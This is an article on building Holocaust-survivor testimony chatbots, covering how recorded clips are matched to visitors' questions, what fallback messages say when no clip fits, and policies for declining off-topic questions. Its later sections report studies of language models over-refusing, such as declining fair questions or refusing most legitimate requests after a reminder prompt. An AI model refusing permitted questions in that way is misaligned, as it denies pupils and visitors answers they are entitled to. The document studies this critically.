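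For the four unanswerable questions, the system gave two wrong clips and two correct fallbacks. That result is compatible with a matcher that recognises anywhere from 15% to 85% of such questions. Measuring this rate to within about six percentage points takes roughly 200 questions without a fitting clip.

Ma and colleagues also compared the system's choices with those of a team member who knew the survivor's story well, and reported 64.3% agreement. The system played the best available answer to 25 of the 42 questions, or 59.5%. Counting the two correct fallbacks as agreement brings the figure to 64.3%, and they should count, because a person who knows the recordings would also have declined.

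Some of Interact's errors had simple causes that new projects can check for. The speech recogniser transcribed the survivor's "identity card" as "ID card", so questions about identity failed to match the answer. Years caused similar mismatches because "1948" and "nineteen forty-eight" share no characters. Staff fixed these problems by editing the text used for matching, without changing the recordings.

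The project also built a dictionary of interchangeable terms, so that "Terezin" would find a clip about Theresienstadt. This is sensible when two names refer to the same place. But the dictionary also relates Auschwitz to the general term "concentration camp", and a system that treated these as interchangeable could answer a question about Auschwitz with a clip about a different camp.

### What counts as a fit

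All of these accuracy figures depend on someone's judgement of whether a clip fits the question. That judgement is hardest when nobody asked the question in the studio, and a good matcher will often use clips for such questions.

An answer recorded for one question can work very well for another. Interact's matcher found what one survivor's parents did for a living after the war in his answer to a different question. A fact like this can usually be reused, as long as it fits the time and place in the new question.

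A less straightforward case came when someone asked Gutter's testimony chatbot what he would do if he met Hitler. It played a recording of him giving a Yiddish curse, which he translated as "go and bury yourself". According to Artstein and colleagues, he had been asked in the studio what he would say to Hitler, or what one question he would ask him.

In the studio, the interviewer asked Gutter only what he would say, and he answered that. Someone who asks the chatbot what he would do may be wondering about revenge, and could conclude from the clip that he would curse Hitler and do nothing more. That may well be his view, but the interviewer didn't ask him about it. On the four-point scale that Traum and colleagues used, one rater might call the clip a direct answer and another an indirect one, and either rating counts as right.

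Artstein and Silver's standard, whether the witness would have replied this way, is more helpful here than the scale. Gutter probably would have, so the clip is acceptable. It would be much less acceptable after "Would you have killed Hitler?", where it could sound like a yes. It would be disastrous after "What would you say to a young German?", because a curse on Hitler would become a curse on a student. That question shares most of its words with "What would you say to Hitler?", so NPCEditor, which works from words, might choose the same clip for both.

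A team can reduce the risk by storing the interviewer's original question with each clip and showing it to whoever links new questions. That person should check that the clip answers the new question and that the witness's words keep their original meaning. Opinions and feelings need the most care. Interact, for example, distinguishes forgiving "the perpetrators" from forgiving "those involved".

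### Matching with embeddings

Many newer systems compare meanings with text embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The builder makes a list for every clip in advance. When a question arrives, the software makes a list for it and measures how closely its direction matches that of each clip's list. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

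Such a model has already learned from large amounts of text that "siblings" and "brothers and sisters" mean the same thing, so a new project can start without thousands of linked questions. The project still needs a threshold, because some clip will always be nearest, even when none answers the question.

*HelloThere* (Chierici and Habash, 2024) describes a test of this design with ordinary people instead of survivors. Twenty-six students recorded answers about themselves, and 64 people questioned the recordings for at least ten minutes at a time. The embedding models dated from 2022 and 2023. If the best similarity score was below 0.29, the system played a default clip such as "I haven't recorded an answer for that question."

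Visitors could click on a suggested question, type their own or speak. The system gave a fallback reply to 0.6% of the clicked questions, 7.1% of the typed ones and 14.3% of the spoken ones. People rated each reply from 1 to 5. Replies to clicked questions averaged 4.6, and replies to spoken questions averaged 3.5. Of the replies to spoken questions, 54.5% got a 4 or 5 and about 14% got a 3.

Unlike the 2015 test, this one included whatever people asked, whether or not a recording answered it. Some versions of the recordings contained only 30 or 60 videos, so many questions must have had no answer. But the ratings don't separate correct fallbacks from missed answers. They also can't give a rate of wrong clips, because the number of rated replies shows that people rated some of the fallbacks too, and a visitor may give a low mark to a correct "I haven't recorded an answer".

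The cutoff of 0.29 would be no use to another project. Chierici and Habash used a similarity of about 0.87 for a different task, grouping questions that meant the same thing. What counts as a high score depends on the model and on whether it compares two questions or a question and an answer. A museum that changes its embedding model has to set the cutoff again using test questions.

Two questions can also have similar embeddings but need different answers. Chierici and Habash mention "What is your name?" and "What is your parent's name?" Such pairs are common in testimony. Questions about the ghetto before and after the walls went up, or about a sister and a mother, may differ by one word that changes which clip is correct.

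A matcher that takes each question alone also cannot identify the person in "What happened to her?" The software needs the previous exchange as well, at least for short follow-ups. *ALIVE* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2025) uses a related idea for recorded lectures. When a student pauses the video to ask a question, the system looks for passages that are similar in meaning to the question and close to the point where the student stopped. A testimony chatbot could similarly give extra weight to clips connected with the one that has just played.

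### Letting a language model choose, or return "none"

A current language model can make the final choice of clip without composing anything the visitor hears. An embedding search first finds, say, the twenty most similar clips. The software then sends the model their transcripts, the new question and the last few exchanges, and instructs it to return either the number of one clip or the word "none". If the reply is not a number from the list, the software uses a fallback.

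This arrangement keeps the witness's words intact because the model can only select clips. It should also handle distinctions that counting words misses. The model has enough information to reject Gutter's food clip if it is given the transcript, the question about the ghetto and a note saying which period he was describing. Without the note, it may make the same mistake as a rater who lacks the historian's knowledge.

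The model can answer "none" even when a recording fits the question. Either it rejected the fitting clip, or the embedding search left that clip off the list, in which case the model was right to reject the twenty it saw. A team should record the list along with the reply so that it can tell whether the model or the search failed. Lengthening the list fixes only search failures.

The opposite mistake is choosing a clip when none fits. Asking the model to pick the best of twenty clips may encourage that, so a builder could instead ask whether each clip answers the question and have the software play one only if the model answers yes. "Choose a clip only if it directly answers the question" will produce more fallbacks than "choose the most relevant clip". Because the instructions now replace the numerical threshold, the people who would have set it should approve the wording.

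The measurements from Gutter's system, Interact and HelloThere all come from older matchers, so they don't show how reliably a current model returns "none". USC trains its current interviews on variations of each question and tests them in several rounds, but its public description doesn't include an error rate. A builder therefore has to measure that reliability on the witness's own clips.

A simple way to make hard test cases is to take a question with a known answer, remove every fitting clip from the collection and ask again. The right reply is then "none", and the remaining clips include the near-misses that the model is most likely to choose by mistake. Removing all the fitting clips takes some work, as each question in the test of Gutter's system had 4.6 of them on average.

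Builders who also want a threshold they can adjust, as before, can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, and clips with a stated confidence of 90 are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

A team can check the model's confidence scores by collecting a few hundred test replies and counting how many are right at each score. Suppose the model gave a confidence of about 90 for 200 clips and 150 of them were right. A score of about 90 then means a 75% chance of being right, so a museum that wants to play only clips with a better than 80% chance should not play them. The scores might also cluster, with nearly every reply at 90 or 95 whether it is right or wrong, in which case no threshold could separate the good clips from the bad.

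If the stated numbers fail the check against real outcomes, the software can ask the model the same question several times, with the clips in a different order each time, and play a clip only if the model keeps choosing it. This takes longer and costs more. It also needs the same check, because a model can choose the same wrong clip every time.

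## What to play when no recording fits

When the software finds no clip that is good enough, it still has to show something, because the visitor is watching the survivor's face for an answer.

### Gutter's five stages

Gutter's system chooses a default clip by counting how many times in a row it has failed to find an answer. Traum and colleagues describe five stages:

1. Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question, on the assumption that the speech recogniser misheard it.
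2. He says that he doesn't know.
3. He says that he can't answer.
4. He suggests a new topic.
5. He makes a quick transition and tells a story.

If a clip passes the threshold at any point, the system plays it and sets the count back to zero.

Asking users to try again made sense with this collection. In later tests, only about 3% of remarks had no direct answer. In the 2015 test, the matcher at the looser setting gave a fallback to 20% of the questions that did have one. On those figures, about six in seven fallbacks were given when a fitting clip was available.

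Most visitors will not get far down the list. If each question had an independent 20% chance of a fallback, four-fifths of fallbacks would be requests to repeat, and only one in 625 runs of failures would reach the story. In practice failures cluster, so visitors will reach the later stages more often, but a team should still put most of its effort into the first default clip.

The counting has two weaknesses. Even a wrong clip resets the count, so a visitor who gets a fallback, then an irrelevant answer, then another fallback is asked both times to repeat the question. The count also carries over to new questions. If a visitor gives up on a misheard question and asks a different one that also fails, Gutter says he doesn't know the answer, although the visitor has asked that question only once.

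### Repeating and rewording

In the published dialogue where the recogniser turned "Have you ever met Hitler?" into "mermaid Hitler", asking for a repeat worked because Gutter had recorded an answer and the matcher had received the wrong words. But the speaker rephrased the question as "Did you ever meet Hitler?", so the new wording may have helped as well as the clearer sound.

An earlier request to repeat a question in the same dialogue went less well. The speaker said "Hello Pinchas, how are you?", which speech recognition turned into "Las Vegas how are you", and Gutter asked for a repeat. The speaker then asked whether Gutter could hear, and never asked again how he was.

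If nobody had recorded an answer, as with the question about Gutter's languages in the proof of concept, the five-stage policy would first have Gutter ask the visitor to repeat the question. The visitor would ask again as clearly as possible, and Gutter would say he didn't know. On the third attempt he would say "I can't answer", and he would suggest another topic only after the fourth.

Asking the user to reword a question is a better first response than asking them to repeat it, because most failures in the 2015 test had little to do with sound, and new wording may help both the speech recogniser and the matcher. LediZ already asks for rewording with Abba Naor's recordings, as Kolb and Kranzlmüller explain in *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses* (2021). The British Interact system was designed to do the same, according to Design Week's *Interactive installation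 preserves Holocaust survivors' memories*.

An even better response would depend on why no recording fits. According to Kolb and Kranzlmüller, Marinelli and Stevens tried this in their 1998 synthetic interview. Their character asked people to rephrase when speech recognition had failed, and steered them to another topic when no answer existed. A current language model could try to separate the two cases by returning "unclear" for nonsensical text such as "mermaid Hitler" and "none" for a sensible question that no clip answers. It would miss recognition errors that happen to make sense, such as "where is lunch", but visitors could spot those if the recognised text appeared on screen.

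### What visitors do after a fallback

The closest observations come from Cayo Gamber, who watched people question the recordings of Renée Firestone, a survivor of Auschwitz-Birkenau, at Holocaust Museum LA. Gamber's more recent paper, *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (2025), covers twenty people, who quickly found they had to learn how to ask questions. Compound questions often failed. For example, one visitor asked whether Firestone had anyone else to support her in the camps when her sister Klara wasn't with her, and got no answer.

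*AI Technology, Holocaust Survivors, and Human Interactions at Holocaust Museums* (Gamber, 2023) describes the fallbacks in more detail. The study covers sixteen people, including Gamber, and some of them may also be among the later twenty. The other fifteen each spent 30 to 90 minutes with the recordings. Firestone's most common default clip was "I still don't catch what you are asking me", followed by a request for another question. Vague follow-ups such as "What happened to you afterwards?" triggered this clip because the system did not keep track of the conversation.

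Many people tried several versions of a question they cared about. Others turned to the museum's sheet of suggested questions because they realised those had answers ready. After some success they became keener to write their own, but after too many failures some went back to the sheet, which Gamber calls a crutch. She suspects that her presence made people more persistent, since they knew she wanted to hear their own questions. A student alone at a laptop would probably give up sooner.

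All fifteen still found the experience poignant, so some failed questions don't ruin a visit. But Gamber doesn't count how often rewording worked. Neither paper compares one fallback with another, so a team choosing between two default clips will have to try both.

Visitors also need a chance to think about how to reword a question. In 2022 they used a microphone that activated the recording, so two people could discuss the wording before asking. By 2023 the museum had removed the microphone, and the system reacted to anything anyone said in the room. Two visitors discussing how to reword a question would set off another reply, and under a policy like Gutter's they would also move the count up a stage. A button that visitors hold down while asking avoids this.

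At some museums, a docent rewords visitors' questions. Ma and colleagues left clarifying questions out of Interact because a facilitator would be there to deal with ambiguity. Leaving them out is reasonable in an auditorium, though Gamber thinks a docent takes away some of the immediacy. It is a poor choice for an unattended kiosk, where Lycan and Artstein found more questions that the system should avoid answering directly.

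### The case for silence

Masha Pearl directs the Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors in need, which helped develop an interactive recording of the survivor Sonia Warshawski. When asked about a subject Warshawski never discussed, the system pauses and stops. Pearl defends this in her Philadelphia Inquirer opinion piece, *AI is preserving Holocaust survivor stories. But should it be trusted?* "That silence is not a limitation," she writes. "That is the whole point." Survivors decide what to tell and what to withhold, so in her view a gap is part of the testimony.

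Pearl objects mainly to generated answers, but her argument also counts against default clips. Gutter recorded some of his default clips only because an interviewer asked him to say them, while silence attributes no words to the witness.

However, many answers are missing for reasons the witness did not choose. Gamber wanted to hear whether Firestone connected the smoke from the chimneys with her own mother's murder, but no wording of the question brought up an answer. She concluded that nobody had asked Firestone about this in the studio. Silence would have suggested that Firestone had decided to keep the answer to herself. It would give the same impression whenever the matcher missed an answer she had recorded.

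A visitor also can't tell silence from a fault, or from the pause before an answer. In an essay for Newsday, Pearl describes the woman on the screen pausing and blinking before she replies. A museum director recalls in Blooloop's *Captured forever in 3D* that a child who tested the British recordings accepted the short delay because everybody needs to think before answering. When the delay varied in the LediZ study, three of the 46 participants complained that the app was unstable.

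Artstein and colleagues fill the time between Gutter's answers with footage of him sitting idle, and switch to footage of him listening intently when someone starts to speak. So if no clip follows, he appears to have heard the question and ignored it.

Silence may work in The Blue Card's own sessions because its *Innovative Holocaust Education Program* includes guided discussion, where someone can explain the silence. A visitor using the chatbot alone needs at least a line of text to explain it.

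### Who should say that there is no answer

The obvious messages are not all true. Their truth depends on whether a fitting clip exists, and the software can't be sure about that.

| Message | If a fitting clip exists | If no fitting clip exists |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Usually false | Often false, since the witness may have known and nobody asked |
| "I wasn't asked that question." | Usually false | True, unless the witness refused to answer it |
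| "No recording answers this question." | False | True |
| "The system did not find a recording that answers this." | True | True |

"I don't know" is the worst of these replies to play in the witness's voice, especially after a question such as "Were there gas chambers at Birkenau?" If the matcher misses the recorded answer, a visitor can film a survivor of the camp saying she doesn't know. "I don't have a comment on that", another of Firestone's default clips, would be hardly any better.

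"I don't know" would often pass Artstein and Silver's test of fair representation, since witnesses do say it. But it also needs to be true, because it is a claim about what the witness knows. A request such as "Could you ask me that in other words?" is safer because it contains no claim that could be false.

Firestone also recorded a much better clip: "It is a very good question, but unfortunately I wasn't asked that question." It reminds visitors that they are watching an interview and doesn't blame their wording. The system should save it for when an answer probably doesn't exist, such as after a reworded question has also failed. If the system plays it too early, the clip may be false, and it discourages a second try that might have worked.

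The visitor should be told that the search didn't find an answer. "No recording answers this question" avoids any claim about what the witness knows, but on the figures for Gutter's system, it would be false about six times out of seven. Because the museum is responsible for the search, the message should come from the museum, through on-screen text, a narrator who is plainly not the witness, or a docent.

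The designers filmed Gutter listening so that visitors would feel he was present, and some will object that a caption about a failed search weakens that feeling. Shoshana Buchholz-Miller of the Illinois museum, whom Gamber quotes, says that once the recording starts answering, "the technology falls away". A student absorbed in a survivor's account of losing her family may not want a reminder that software chose the video.

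The objection has some force, but visitors seem able to value the conversation while knowing that no live person is answering. One of Gamber's participants said he felt obliged to ask meaningful questions even though he was talking to an AI. In the LediZ study, 41% felt as if they were talking to a real human being, yet 88% wanted museums or schools to use such recordings regularly. Neither study tested captions, so how much a caption would detract from the conversation is still a guess.

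Keeping up the illusion can also lead to false answers. When the speaker in the "mermaid Hitler" dialogue asked whether Gutter could hear, the system played a clip in which he says, "I can see you and I can hear you." Gutter could truthfully say that to an interviewer in the studio, but it is false when played to a museum visitor.

The few LediZ participants who opposed regular use feared that technical failures would reflect badly on the real witness rather than on the system. This is another good reason to have the witness make only requests and true statements about the interview, and to have the museum apologize for failed searches.

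### Offering questions that have answers

A notice that ends with "no recording found" leaves the visitor to guess what to try next. Suggested questions solve that, and in the HelloThere test they almost never led to a fallback.

Some museums build the whole exhibit this way. Melbourne Holocaust Museum's *History remembered so it's never relived* offers 18 common questions and lets students choose which survivor answers. This removes the need for a fallback, but students can't ask anything outside the list. The online programme in the Museum of Jewish Heritage's *Survivor Stories* (2025) lets users ask their own questions and recommends starting with "Tell me about yourself". It then plays the best answer to that first question from any of its survivors.

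When a witness has no recording that fits and the collection includes other witnesses, the chatbot could tell the visitor that another survivor has answered the question and offer to play that clip. The visitor should choose, because an unannounced switch would end the conversation they were having.

Unlike a printed sheet, software can suggest questions based on what the visitor has just asked. The matcher has already ranked the clips, so the screen can show the studio questions that the top three clips answer. After "mermaid Hitler", one of them might well have been about meeting Hitler. A clip that is too doubtful to play can still provide a good suggestion, because the visitor can see whether its question is the one they meant. Staff should remove questions from the suggestions if they would be upsetting or confusing out of context.

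A simpler policy than Gutter's would have two stages. After the first failure, the witness asks the visitor to shorten or rephrase the question. After the second, the museum's notice appears with three suggestions. One of these could be the story that Gutter's system starts at the fifth stage, so that a visitor who has asked about a death doesn't hear a story about something else without choosing it.

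### Playing a doubtful clip with a warning

The system could also warn the visitor before playing a clip that may not fit. Design Week reports that Interact sorted matches by confidence. It played a confident match at once. Before a close match, the survivor would say "I believe I understand your question", and if there was no match, the system would ask the visitor to reword the question.

That account comes from an undated trade article written before private testing had begun. The project's chapter, by Ma and colleagues, describes only one threshold, above which the system plays the best answer and below which it plays none. Chris Walker, who spoke to Design Week and whose company designed the exhibit, is a co-author of that chapter. The team may have planned the middle level and dropped it, or left it out of the chapter. Builders should treat the middle level as an untested idea.

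Playing an uncertain clip with a warning is still worth considering because the warning reduces the harm if the clip is wrong. If a wrong clip does four times as much harm as a right clip does good, a clip is worth playing only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. A warning that halved the harm would lower that cutoff to about 67%. The clips between the two thresholds in Gutter's test were right only about half the time, so a warning would have to cut the harm to a quarter to make them worth playing.

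The reported wording, "I believe I understand your question," would probably make matters worse because it reassures visitors about the clips most likely to be wrong. "This may not be quite what you asked" would be more useful, and showing it as a caption would avoid an awkward cut between two pieces of film.

### When the visitor has to catch the mistake

All of these fallbacks depend on the system detecting its own failure. Traum and colleagues call a detected failure a non-understanding, a term from earlier work on spoken dialogue. They call a wrong clip a misunderstanding, which only the visitor can notice.

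Gamber asked Firestone's recording, "Were you ever violated in Auschwitz?", and got an unrelated answer. She tried again using the word "raped", and asked whether Firestone had known anyone who was raped. Finally she asked, "Did men ever come into your side of the women's camp?" In the clip that played, Firestone describes seeing her father among a group of male prisoners and trying to hide because she was ashamed of her shaved head and prisoner's uniform.

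Gamber found this story extraordinary and was glad to have reached it, but it didn't answer her question. A less determined visitor would have stopped at the first irrelevant reply, perhaps believing that Firestone had avoided the subject.

Gutter's rule against repeating a clip within four turns helps when the first clip was wrong, although its designers only meant it to prevent repetition. A visitor who asks the same question again gets a different clip, if another one passes the threshold. The rule is less helpful when the first clip was right but someone at the back of the room didn't hear it, so the system should treat "Could you say that again?" as a request to replay the last clip.

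"That's not what I asked" needs special handling too, since a matcher would otherwise search the testimony for an answer to it. The system could play the next clip that passes the threshold or, if there is none, show the notice and suggestions. Gutter's mobile app had a button for marking a reply as inappropriate, but the team used those reports only to train the matcher later. The same button could also bring up another answer for the user.

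## Declining questions outside the witness's testimony

The fallbacks described so far are for questions that the chatbot would have answered if it had found a suitable clip. An institution will also want the chatbot to decline some questions even when a clip scores well. Unlike failed matches, which depend on what the team recorded and how the visitor worded the question, these refusals follow from a policy that someone at the institution has to write.

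A refusal also needs its own wording, so that users know rephrasing the question won't help. When someone asks who will be the next president or who will win a basketball championship, Gutter's recording replies, "I'm afraid I cannot answer that question," according to USC's Viterbi engineering school. The reply is polite and true, but users can't tell from it whether rephrasing would help.

When Chicago magazine asked Fritzie Fritzshall's recording about President Trump in 2017, it replied, "I don't want to talk about that." Fritzshall, an Auschwitz survivor, had filmed her answers in 2015, before he took office, so she cannot have been talking about his presidency. The reply was risky because a visitor could still take it as a sign that she disliked him.

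Off-scope questions can be very common. Kucia, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Museums More Interactive?*, logged 727 questions to a talking chatbot at an art exhibition in Warsaw, and a language model classified only a fifth of them as fully on topic. Visitors to a survivor's recording probably stay closer to the subject, since they know whose life they are asking about. In the samples that Lycan and Artstein coded, about 12% of the system's responses in Washington and 8% in Illinois were correct fallbacks, compared with 3% of remarks that were unanswerable in the project's own tests. Those figures include on-topic questions that the recordings didn't cover, so they are only a rough guide to how many questions were off-scope.

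### A draft policy

None of the testimony projects described here has published a scope policy, so the table is a draft for an institution to change. The replies come from the museum, as captions or announcements, because the museum decided to decline the questions. Most of the replies use Gutter's 2014 interview as the example.

| Type of question | For playing a clip | For declining or referring | Suggested rule and reply |
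|---|---|---|---|
| General history: "How many people died at Majdanek?" | He may have described what he saw there. | One prisoner could not count the dead, and historians revise the figures. | Refer. "Mr Gutter can tell you what he saw at Majdanek. You will find the number of victims in the exhibition." |
| Other people's experiences: "What was it like to hide on a farm?" | He may have known someone who did. | Another witness can speak from experience. | Refer. "Aaron Elster hid on farms and in an attic. Would you like to hear from him?" |
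| Events after the recording: "What did you think of the pandemic?" | An older clip may concern something similar. | He cannot have been talking about it. | Decline. "Mr Gutter recorded most of this interview in 2014, so it does not cover later events." |
| Present-day politics: "Who should I vote for?" | He may have recorded general views on democracy or prejudice. | Visitors would hear a general remark as his opinion on a current dispute. | Decline. "The museum does not use this interview to answer questions about current politics." |
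| Requests for advice: "I'm being bullied. What should I do?" | He may have recorded a message for young people. | He knew nothing about this visitor, who may need real help. | Refer. "This is a recording and cannot advise you. Please talk to a teacher or a member of staff." |
| Small talk: "Tell me a joke." | Visitors get to know him as a person. | Very little, unless he closed the subject. | Answer. If no clip fits: "The system did not find a recording that answers this." |
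| Whether the witness is alive or real: "Are you still alive?" | A clip about the recording itself would be honest. | Clips about his present life can become false. | Answer, with a caption that staff keep up to date. "Aaron Elster recorded these answers before he died in 2018." |

Whether the witness is still alive also affects clips that nobody thinks of as sensitive. Gamber notes that most of the survivors who recorded interviews for Dimensions in Testimony have since died. "Where do you live now?" was among the most frequent questions in Washington, so while the witness is alive, staff should list the clips about the witness's present life and decide what caption to add after the witness dies.

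If the table doesn't cover a subject, a team can first check whether the interviewer asked about it in the studio. If so, the witness's answer is part of the testimony, and the chatbot should play it unless the witness asked otherwise. USC Shoah Foundation has promised its interviewees and their families that it will not censor any response. Hiding a survivor's recorded opinion on immigration would arguably break that promise. The foundation could still keep the promise if the chatbot were barred from using that opinion to answer a question about this year's election, because visitors could hear it by asking what the interviewer asked.

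### Jokes and favourite colours

Visitors evidently think jokes have a place in an exhibit about genocide, though a curator might well decide otherwise. In the Washington sample, they asked Gutter for a joke twelve times, as often as they asked "What happened to your family?" They asked for his favourite colour six times.

Fritzshall recorded an answer for visitors who ask her for a joke. She says that her husband, Norman, was the biggest joke teller ever, but that she doesn't remember a single joke. Visitors who ask learn something about her marriage, but a filter that allowed only questions about the Holocaust would have blocked their question. After Elster's death, a staff member at the Illinois museum told Scripps News that they sometimes asked his recording for a joke or a favourite story, just to have a little time with a friend.

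The software doesn't need to stop visitors from making small talk. A class with half an hour could spend ten minutes on it, but a teacher or docent can move the class along, and a visitor alone at a kiosk isn't keeping anyone waiting.

### A political question and a clip that almost fits

In The Forward's *I spoke to a Holocaust survivor's 3D hologram*, a reporter asks Renée Firestone's recording about Black Lives Matter. The system played the clip in which Firestone says that nobody asked her that question. This was a good result because she had filmed the interview about five years earlier.

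The same recording contains a clip that would have sounded like a better answer. Firestone says "everybody who watches injustice being done to somebody should speak up", and she urges people not to stand by. If the matcher had played that clip, the reporter would have heard Firestone endorse a movement that nobody had asked her about. Someone asking about a protest for the opposite cause could have heard the same clip and concluded that she was on their side. A stricter threshold might not stop such a clip, because the clip is close in meaning to the question.

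Firestone's daughter Klaire told The Forward that the family has worried since the beginning of the internet about people manipulating her mother's image and words. A museum could accidentally do this even if it used only genuine footage.

A serious objection to declining such questions is that Firestone was plainly talking about the present as well as the past, and a museum that never lets visitors connect her words with current events turns her advice into a historical curiosity. The museum can meet this objection by leaving the connection to the visitor. A caption could read: "Renée Firestone was not asked about this. She did talk about what people should do when they see injustice. Would you like to hear that?" The visitor then knows the clip is about a principle. The museum would have to make the same offer after questions about any political movement, because offering the clip for only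 some causes would be taking sides.

### Three ways to detect off-scope questions

The simplest method uses the existing matcher. Staff write questions such as "Who should I vote for?" and link them to a refusal, just as they link other questions to answers. This requires no new software, and staff can add a question as soon as they notice it causing trouble.

Nobody can list every off-scope question. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of keeping customer-service assistants at Uber to their purpose, and rated matching against stored examples the least accurate. This method handled requests unlike the examples poorly. It can also confuse questions with similar wording, such as "Who did your father vote for?", which the chatbot should answer, and "Who would you vote for?", which it should decline.

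A team could instead train a classifier to check each question before it reaches the matcher. This is a small model that learns from questions labelled as inside or outside the policy, and it can classify a question in a few milliseconds. But a new project won't have many labelled questions, and the team would have to label questions and train the model again whenever the policy changed. Uber's team found that its trained classifier performed worse when an assistant's scope changed.

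The third option is to give a language model the written policy and the visitor's question. The model returns "allow" or the name of a rule. If it returns a rule, the software shows the museum's prepared reply for that rule, so the visitor never sees anything the model wrote. Staff can change the policy by editing a page of text. However, the check delays the reply. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, measured a typical delay of about one second for a small commercial model, and 1.8 seconds or more for the slowest 5% of requests. Uber cut the typical delay to about a tenth of a second by running a model on its own servers.

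These methods can also work together. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a quick classifier for clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model.

### How well detection works

None of the research on these methods used a testimony chatbot. The standard test has been CLINC150, a 2019 dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. It covers 150 kinds of request and includes 1,000 test questions that fit none of them. Rodrigues and Vas used it in 2026 to compare a trained classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of request types. Haiku caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope questions, while the classifier caught 58.1%. The classifier was better at ordinary requests, identifying 96% correctly compared with 89% for Haiku.

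How often language models refuse off-scope questions varies greatly with the kind of question. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models a written role, such as scheduling medical appointments, and then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. The leading commercial models of 2025 refused 95% to 99.9% of these questions and accepted at least 94% of the requests that fit their role. Cheaper models were much less consistent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the unrelated questions.

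Off-topic questions from real users can be harder to recognise than an exam question put to an appointment scheduler. *Fence* (2026) used 200 real queries to a working system, 46 of them off-topic, and GPT-5.2 sorted only 72% correctly. A filter that let everything through would have scored 77%. A small model trained for the task reached 76% but balanced the two kinds of query better than GPT-5.2, with an average F-score of 0.66 against 0.45. Newer models may do better, but a museum should expect its own questions to be more like these than like exam questions. For example, people would disagree about whether "Could it happen again?" is about current politics or about the lessons a survivor draws from his life.

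The way the policy is written greatly affects how many off-scope messages a model catches. When the Uber team gave its model only a general description of an assistant, the model caught 57% of them. A list of permitted subjects raised this to 83%, and one round of corrections to the list raised it to 93.5%. With only a list of prohibited subjects, the model caught 14.5%. That list mostly described attacks, so a museum's list of off-scope subjects would probably do better, but it would still miss subjects its writers hadn't thought of.

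A testimony policy should therefore begin by listing the topics visitors may ask about, such as the witness's family, beliefs and life before, during and after the war, as well as the interview itself and small talk. The 93.5% figure is probably higher than a museum would see, because the researchers generated most of the test messages and labelled them using the same list they gave the model.

A list of a dozen broad permitted subjects should work better than a list of a thousand clip titles. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that language models were better at spotting out-of-scope remarks when they had fewer categories to choose from.

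Models also apply rules less accurately when the rules have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules in a written safety policy a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set in 54% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions. The task is harder than a yes-or-no decision about scope, but one common mistake, reacting to a keyword without checking whether the rule applied, would matter in a museum. A model that treats "vote" as a sign of current politics would decline "Could your parents vote in Poland?" A short rule with a date, such as "no politics after 2014", is safer than a general ban with a paragraph of exceptions.

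### When the question has no answer at all

Related research tests whether language models decline unanswerable questions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that models built to reason at length often fail to decline them. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to reply "I don't know" and tests it on the same benchmark. The benchmark pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones so that a model can't do well by declining everything.

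The benchmark's unanswerable questions include those with a false premise, those whose answer has changed, those that nobody can answer yet and those that are a matter of opinion. A testimony chatbot needs to answer some of these. "Have you forgiven them?" is a matter of opinion, and the witness is the one person who can answer it. A question with a false premise, such as that Gutter settled in the United States, should bring up the clip in which he corrects it. The model should therefore be instructed to decline a question based on whether the museum's policy allows it. If the model is told to judge whether questions are answerable, it may decline the very personal questions that people come to ask a survivor.

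### What a pupil loses when the chatbot declines a fair question

Even an accurate detector will refuse many fair questions, because they far outnumber off-scope ones. Suppose visitors ask 1,000 questions and 50 are off-scope. Uber's best setting caught 93.5% of off-scope messages and wrongly blocked about 3.6% of in-scope ones. At those rates, the chatbot would refuse 47 off-scope questions and 34 fair ones, so about four in ten refusals would be mistakes. Adding the list of prohibited subjects to the permitted ones raised the share of wrongly blocked messages to 8.2%, or 78 mistaken refusals in this example. About half of the real customer messages that Zaera and colleagues' tuned model flagged as off-scope were in-scope.

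A team can avoid some of these mistakes by checking scope after the matcher has chosen a clip. If someone asks what 12 times 14 is, no clip will pass the threshold, and the system can truthfully give its usual notice that it did not find a recording. When a clip does pass, the model can use the clip's transcript and the interviewer's original question to check whether playing it would make the witness appear to comment on something else. A request for help with bullying, or a question about whether the witness is alive, should get its own reply whatever the matcher finds. No testimony project has reported testing this order of steps.

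Some of the fair questions that a chatbot might wrongly decline are among the most valuable. Gamber saw people ask Firestone's recording how much she weighed when she was liberated, and thought they felt freer to ask such things than they would have with Firestone in the room. A cautious model might decline that question as rude or irrelevant, although the answer would teach a pupil a great deal about starvation in the camps. A pupil whose question was declined in front of the class might also decide that it had been wrong to ask.

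*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes undergraduates who rewrote their request after a refusal and others who didn't try again, and concludes that a well-worded refusal can reduce engagement as much as a wrong answer. A 13-year-old speaking into a microphone in front of thirty classmates will probably be less persistent than a student working alone.

Teams that tighten the refusal policy after a single embarrassing answer can easily make the chatbot refuse more fair questions. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question telling the model to focus on its original instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then refused every plain off-topic question, but the share of proper requests it accepted fell from 97% to 57%. Anyone who tightens the policy should rerun a set of fair questions before visitors use the new version.

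### Giving the reason

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusals in which a model says it can't comply, cites a rule or calls the request wrong. They gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models, and most of the models usually called the request wrong. That blames the person asking, which may be fair when the request is harmful. But a pupil who asks a survivor about an election has done nothing wrong, so "It is not appropriate to ask about politics" is a bad reply. "The museum does not use this interview to answer questions about current politics" is better because it presents the refusal as the museum's decision.

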